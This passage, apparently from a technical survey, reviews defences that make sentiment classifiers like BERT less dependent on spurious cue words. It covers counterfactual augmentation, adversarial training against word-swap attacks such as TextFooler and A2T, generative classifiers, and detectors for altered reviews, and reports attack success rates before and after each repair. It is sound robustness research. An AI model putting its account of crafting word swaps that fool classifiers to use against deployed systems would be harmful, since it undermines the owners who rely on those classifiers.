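The main test uses reviews that people edited just enough to reverse the sentiment. The word "free" stays in place while the correct label changes, so a classifier that relies on it does badly. The table gives accuracy on ordinary reviews, then on edited ones.

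| Training texts | Film reviews | Sentences from film reviews | Sentences from Kindle reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 81.6% / 61.5% | 71.1% / 60.5% | 88.8% / 51.4% |
| With copies, sentiment words found by program | 74.2% / 74.4% | 68.5% / 66.0% | 86.6% / 62.4% |
| With copies, sentiment words listed by people | 77.3% / 85.7% | 68.5% / 72.6% | 75.2% / 72.0% |
| With copies written by people | 81.8% / 86.9% | 70.5% / 76.2% | – |

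Wang and Culotta's main reported gain of 12 to 25 points depends on people listing nearly 300 sentiment words per dataset. When the program finds the words itself, the gain is 5.5 to 13 points, because it found only 32 words for films (27 correct) and 23 for Kindle books (19 correct). Listing about 100 words was enough for most of the improvement. An auditor who has cleaned TOKI's keyword lists has already done much of this work.

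With the full list, the Kindle classifier lost 13.6 points on ordinary reviews, although they describe the loss on such reviews as slight. Some loss is expected, since cue words help on ordinary reviews. However, copies written by people barely reduced performance on film reviews, so clumsy automatic edits probably cause much of the loss.

The repair also left much of the reliance in place. The weight of "free" shrank from −1.41 to −0.92, about two thirds of its original size. One likely reason is that the program can copy only texts that contain a word on its list. Suppose "free" appears in 80 negative and 20 positive reviews. Copying all of them with the opposite label would give 100 of each. If the program can copy only half, "free" ends up in 90 negative and 60 positive reviews, and still predicts a negative review.

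*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) raises a more serious objection, that the model may learn to rely only on the edited words. For example, if a review calls a book "boring" and "overlong" and the program changes only "boring", the positive copy still says the book is overlong. After enough such copies, "overlong" is equally common in both classes, and the classifier learns to ignore a genuine complaint. The paper shows mathematically that editing only a few of the genuine features can give a higher test error than adding no copies. It recommends more varied edits, and *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) takes a step toward them by automatically generating looser rewrites.

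Results on unfamiliar texts are mixed. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) found that models trained with counterfactual examples did better than ordinary models on data from other domains. They were less accurate than ordinary models on adversarial texts, although the attacks did not cause a larger drop in their accuracy.

Chen, Xia and Yu (2021), in *Reinforced Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Dual Sentiment Classification*, confirm that mixing automatically generated opposites into the training set generally lowers ordinary accuracy. They instead train one classifier on the original reviews and another on the opposites. To classify a new review, their system also writes its opposite, turning "a good and funny story" into something like "a bad and dull tale". If the first classifier's confidence is too low, the system uses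 the second classifier's prediction for the opposite text. Ordinary accuracy on short film reviews rose from 87.1% to 88.2% with BERT and from 76.0% to 78.9% with an LSTM. This method avoids the loss of accuracy but requires running a text generator and a second classifier.

### Training on attacked texts

In adversarial training, the classifier's owner attacks some of the training reviews, gives the altered reviews their original labels, and trains the classifier on both versions.

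Samanta and Mehta used their genre-word attack on IMDB reviews to reduce a classifier's reliance on spurious words. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 78.5% on attacked test reviews and from 74.5% to 78.0% on unaltered ones. On a second task, guessing the gender of Twitter users, accuracy rose from 50.1% to 60.1% on attacked texts but fell from 63.4% to 61.7% on unaltered ones.

The apparently complete repair on IMDB may not protect the classifier against a fresh attack, because Samanta and Mehta used the same attack to make the training and test texts and don't report running it again on the retrained classifier. Yoo and Qi ran both kinds of test on a BERT classifier trained with A2T. It correctly labelled 94% of the IMDB texts with which TextFooler had fooled the old classifier, but when they ran TextFooler on the new classifier, the attack still succeeded on 66% of reviews.

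Yoo and Qi train for one pass over the ordinary reviews, followed by three passes with attacked texts added. Before each of those three, they attack the current version of the classifier until they have enough altered texts to equal 20% of the training set. The classifier then minimises

$$L(x, y) + \alpha\, L(x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

where $L$ is its error, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked version of review $x$, and $\alpha$ is 1, so both kinds of text count equally. Attacking more than 20% didn't make the classifier more robust. At the six seconds per IMDB review that A2T took in their speed test, 4,000 attacks before each of three passes would take about 20 hours on one machine, and failed attacks would add to that.

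The table shows attack success rates on BERT before and after this training.

| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% |
| Particle swarm attack | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% |

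The training works well against A2T, the attack it used. It also helps against other attacks on IMDB, but on short film reviews most of them succeed almost as often as before. Ordinary accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points on all three datasets. Part of the benefit may come from more varied text, because adding reviews translated into German and back cut A2T's success on IMDB to 33.1% without any attack in training.

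The choice of attack matters because a classifier learns wrong labels from badly altered texts. When Yoo and Qi trained with the version of A2T that takes replacements from BERT's predictions, accuracy on unaltered texts fell on all three datasets, and TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%. Samanta and Mehta's "real whiner" would also be a poor training example because its label would be wrong.

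A2T training can also miss spurious cue words. TextAttack's version of A2T does not swap "through", so the training data never includes a review in which "through" has changed but the label has not. An owner who wants such examples has to use an attack that swaps non-keywords.

### Adding words typical of the other class

Xu and colleagues come closer to this with SP-Defense, the counterpart to their single-word attack. They continue training the classifier for 20,000 batches. In half of each batch, they replace one word per text with the word that the gradient suggests is most likely to cause a mistake. The other half mixes original texts, texts with one random replacement, and texts into which they put a word typical of another class. For a text of class $y$, they draw that word from

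$$T(y) = \{\,t : \max_{y' \neq y} \log f(t, y') - \log f(t, y) > 1\,\}$$

where $f(t, y)$ is the frequency of word $t$ in class $y$. With natural logarithms, the word has to be about 2.7 times as common in some other class.

If "seagal" is on the list for positive reviews, the classifier will train on texts that contain the word and keep their positive label, as its owner would want. But the list relies on counts alone, so it will also include "boring". Replacing a random word with "boring" could remove the only praise in a short review and leave a complaint labelled positive. Restricting the list to cleaned non-keywords should avoid this, though Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

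| Classifier and texts | Ordinary accuracy | SP-Attack's success | SP-Attack's success after A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, short film reviews | 87.7% → 87.5% | 93.5% → 61.8% | 69.3% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 80.6% → 79.3% | 82.1% → 68.8% | 69.5% |
| DistilBERT, short film reviews | 85.9% → 85.1% | 73.2% → 73.4% | 88.8% |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 78.7% → 78.2% | 85.1% → 73.0% | 80.5% |

The defence did not help DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on short film reviews, and for BERT on SST-2 it barely beat A2T training. Xu and colleagues also estimated how often a word from the vocabulary cannot flip a correctly labelled review in any position. For BERT on short film reviews, this rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training texts but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test texts. Much of what the classifier learned seems to be specific to the reviews it trained on.

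Shen, Li and Chen (2022), in *KATG*, write whole new sentences around nouns that are typical of the other class. They first list "label-irrelevant" words. A word goes on the list if it is a common noun and its gradient score is in the lowest 30% of the words in its sentence. For a sentence of class $i$ and another class $j$, they take the nouns that are on the lists of both classes and compute

$$r(w) = \frac{\text{frequency of } w \text{ in class } i}{\text{frequency of } w \text{ in class } j}$$

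They keep the nouns with the lowest ratios, for example the lowest 50, and pick six sentences of class $j$ that contain at least one of them. A text generator then combines the original sentence with information from these six. They add the new sentence to the training set only if a classifier still labels it $i$.

In one example, the original is a positive review of a bicycle, and the negative reviews mention a Blackberry and an iPhone 4s. The generated review praises an "Amazing Iphone4s" and says its owner was tired of "the old expensive Blackberry". It is positive but contains two product names that were more common in complaints.

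TOKI takes its non-keywords from words with high importance scores, whereas KATG uses a low score as evidence that a noun is irrelevant. A strong cue word can still qualify as irrelevant under KATG's rule, because a low score in one sentence of each class seems to be enough, but the rule doesn't select for words the classifier relies on. It also excludes "through", which isn't a noun.

To compare KATG with other attacks, Shen and colleagues collected 1,000 texts from each attack that had fooled a convolutional network trained on SST-2. From each set, they added 500 texts to the training data and tested on the other 500. The original classifier would score zero on each test set because every text had fooled it. The other attacks included Lex-AT, which replaces words with the help of WordNet, and CAT-Gen, which rewrites sentences while controlling an attribute such as gender.

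| Test texts from | Trained on TextFooler | Trained on Alzantot and colleagues | Trained on Lex-AT | Trained on CAT-Gen | Trained on KATG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | – | 83.4% | 84.0% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| Alzantot and colleagues | 80.6% | – | 83.4% | 81.7% | 86.9% |
| Lex-AT | 76.7% | 78.2% | – | 80.5% | 82.3% |
| CAT-Gen | 55.2% | 59.8% | 63.4% | – | 82.7% |
| KATG | 54.0% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 63.8% | – |
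| Average | 66.7% | 68.7% | 72.4% | 77.1% | 84.5% |

Classifiers trained on other attacks scored only 53% to 64% on KATG texts, while KATG training gave an average of 84.5% across the other four attacks. Comparing these four-attack averages exaggerates KATG's lead, because each one leaves out the attack used in training, and only KATG's therefore excludes the KATG texts, the hardest test set. On the three test sets that KATG and CAT-Gen training share, KATG averages 85.1% and CAT-Gen 81.5%, a lead of 3.6 points instead of the 7.4 between their four-attack averages. The same comparison with TextFooler training still gives KATG a lead of 13 points.

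The low scores on KATG texts could also be due to wrong labels. The generator takes material from reviews of the opposite class, so some of its sentences may have changed sentiment. Shen and colleagues checked the quality of the texts only with automatic scores for similarity and fluency. But training on the texts raised ordinary accuracy on SST-2 from 80.6% to 82.4% for this network and from 92.6% to 93.7% for BERT, which would be surprising if many labels were wrong.

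Choosing sentences by their nouns seems to help. When Shen and colleagues picked the six sentences at random, average accuracy on attacked texts fell from 84.5% to 77.7%, and ordinary accuracy across four datasets fell from 89.5% to 87.7%. In a separate comparison, training on generated texts with label-irrelevant words gave 84.2% accuracy, against 81.9% for texts without them, even though fewer texts had such words. The smaller gap suggests that much of the benefit comes from new sentences in general. All these tests reuse old attack texts, and TextFooler's 66% success rate against Yoo and Qi's retrained classifier is a reason to expect fresh attacks to succeed more often.

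### Learning to predict the text from the label

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the text. Once it can use the word "through" to label most negative reviews correctly and confidently, its error on those reviews is close to zero and it learns little more from them. A *generative classifier* learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the whole text given the label, so it has to keep learning about every word.

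Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, build one for text by training a small language model from scratch with a class marker at the start of each text. To classify a new text, they run the model once per class and choose the label with the highest

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, y)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th piece of the text and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. If the classes aren't equally common, $\log p(y)$ has to be added.

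The title is broader than the evidence on text supports. Four of the five datasets contain images, and the fifth, CivilComments, concerns toxic comments, not sentiment. The "worst group" in the table is the group of comments that a classifier labels least accurately, for instance because mentions of a minority cause it to make errors.

| Training on CivilComments | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
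|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Standard, drawing equally from each class | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier does best on the worst group, but drawing equally from toxic and harmless comments achieves more than half of that gain and lowers ordinary accuracy by only half a point. Using the generative classifier instead adds 3.3 points on the worst group but reduces ordinary accuracy by another 10. Model design doesn't explain the generative classifier's lead, because the same language model scored 35.7% on the worst group when Li and colleagues trained it in the standard way.

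Generative classifiers can still use cue words. If "seagal" is more common in negative reviews, a good model of negative reviews will give it a higher probability than a model of positive reviews will, and that counts towards the negative label. Li and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers favour features that agree with the label consistently. In a simulation with artificial data, the generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature as long as the genuine one was reliable. When they made the genuine feature noisier, the generative method did worse than the standard one on both ordinary and shifted data. Sentiment words are fairly noisy because of negation and sarcasm, so reviews may be difficult for this method.

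*Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) found mixed results for text. With full training sets, generative classifiers of the kind Li and colleagues built, which predict a text piece by piece from left to right, had lower F1 scores than standard classifiers and were less robust when the researchers dropped or replaced words. A type that predicts masked words did better than standard classifiers when it had plenty of training data, but it was less robust than standard ones with similar scores. Random word noise differs from a misleading cue, but it is closer to a word-swap attack than anything in the CivilComments test. Generative classifiers are worth testing for sentiment, but balancing the classes is an easier thing to try first.

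### Checking reviews as they arrive

Tuck and Verma leave the classifier alone and try to recognise altered texts. Their detector, GPS, ranks the words of a review by gradient length and masks the top 20 one at a time. For each, it measures how far the text's embedding moves:

$$s_k = 1 - \cos(e, \tilde e_k)$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the full text and $\tilde e_k$ is the embedding with word $k$ masked. On average, masking moved the embedding about twice as far in attacked texts as in ordinary ones (0.028 against 0.014). A small network, trained on examples of both kinds, reads the importance and movement of each word and decides whether someone has altered the text.

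On film and Yelp reviews, GPS classified 86% to 92% of texts correctly under TextFooler and 76% to 87% under BERT-Attack. A detector trained on one attack often works on another, but one trained on misspellings reached an F1 score of only 0.65 on BERT-Attack. Masking five words instead of 20 kept over 98% of the performance, so the method can run with modest computation.

Half of the test texts were attacked, a far higher share than in normal use. Suppose 1% of 10,000 reviews are attacked, and GPS catches 92% of those but wrongly flags 8% of the honest ones. It would flag 92 attacked reviews and 792 honest ones. A shop could have a person check the flagged reviews but couldn't sensibly delete them all. GPS also has no attack to detect in an honest favourable review that happens to contain "through", though the classifier may still get the review wrong because of that word.

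Enhos and colleagues try to undo the attack. They assume that every review has been altered and search it for words in their dictionary of harmful swaps. If they find "brainy", for example, they make a version of the review with "brilliant" instead. If there are several candidate replacements, they make several versions. They then classify all the versions, including the review as received, and take a majority vote. In a tie, they choose the opposite of the prediction for the review as received.

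On IMDB reviews, the F1 score with this defence was 97.4 against TextFooler, 95.4 against TextBugger (which also makes spelling changes), 92.4 against BERT-Attack and 88.4 against PWWS. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 91.9%, the highest of the five defences compared. TextFooler is the most favourable test for this defence, because Enhos and colleagues built the dictionary with a modified version of TextFooler.

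The defence finds only 22.1% of the altered words and restores the exact original for 78.7% of those, or about 17% of all altered words. FGWS, a rival method that replaces rare words with common ones, finds 68.9% and restores 42.0% of those, or about 29% overall. So the high scores can't come from recovering the original review. They probably come from reversing the few swaps that mattered most, since one reversal may be enough to restore the original label.

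The dictionary needs rebuilding for each classifier because the most effective swaps differ between models. It also contains few names, so it would do little against swaps such as "seagal" for "spielberg".

### Judging a repair

A repair can lower the attack success rate without reducing the classifier's reliance on spurious words. As before, a swap flips a prediction if its effect $d$ on the log-odds is larger than the margin $m$. Suppose a negative review has a margin of 1.3, and replacing "through" has an effect of 1.6, so the label flips. A repair that makes the classifier respond more strongly to "boring" might raise the margin to 2.5. The swap now fails, but replacing "through" still has an effect of 1.6, and the word can still determine the label of a review with no clear praise or complaint.

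Something similar happened in Wang and Culotta's experiment. In the full-length film reviews that their repair had corrected, they found that heavier sentiment words contributed more than lighter spurious ones. The reverse was true in the single-sentence datasets.

Two invented repairs show what to measure:

| Measurement | No repair | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary reviews | 94% | 94% | 93% |
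| Accuracy on positive reviews with "through" | 70% | 72% | 87% |
| Success of the attack used in training | 40% | 12% | 22% |
| Success of an attack not used in training | 80% | 77% | 61% |
| Average effect of replacing "through" | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Repair B has reduced the classifier's reliance on "through", whereas repair A has mostly trained it to withstand one attack, even though repair A looks better if you read only the first and third rows.

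Reducing a classifier's reliance on a cue word should lower its accuracy on ordinary reviews a little if the word was helping. A word that occurs in 5% of reviews can account for a loss of at most 5 percentage points. A larger loss means that the change has damaged something else or weakened many cues at once.

The most direct test is to measure the classifier's accuracy on reviews where the cue word suggests the wrong sentiment, but if the word is rare, there may be too few of these reviews for a precise estimate. For example, an accuracy of 80% on 50 positive reviews that contain "seagal" has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 11 points. The tester can add reviews by having people rewrite negative ones to be positive while keeping the name. These reviews and any near-copies must stay out of the training set.

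The tester should attack the repaired classifier from scratch. At least one attack should use a source of replacement words that the training didn't use, and at least one should be able to change "the" and "through". A comparison classifier trained on the same number of extra texts with random changes is also useful. When Xu and colleagues trained one, random changes alone cut SP-Attack's success against BERT on short film reviews from 93.5% to 84.2%.

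The last measurement is a fresh search for cue words, because a repair can create new ones. If an attack often puts "brainy" into positive reviews and the owner trains the classifier on the altered reviews, "brainy" may become a cue for the positive class. The tester should rebuild the word pools from the repaired classifier and have people sort them again, instead of rechecking only the old list.

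Ravuru and Srivastava's search can supplement the pools because their language model writes each suspected pattern as a small true-or-false test that a program can run on any text. The tester can run the same tests on the old and new classifiers' mistakes. The search has to include the texts that the repair added, since they may introduce patterns that are absent from the original reviews.
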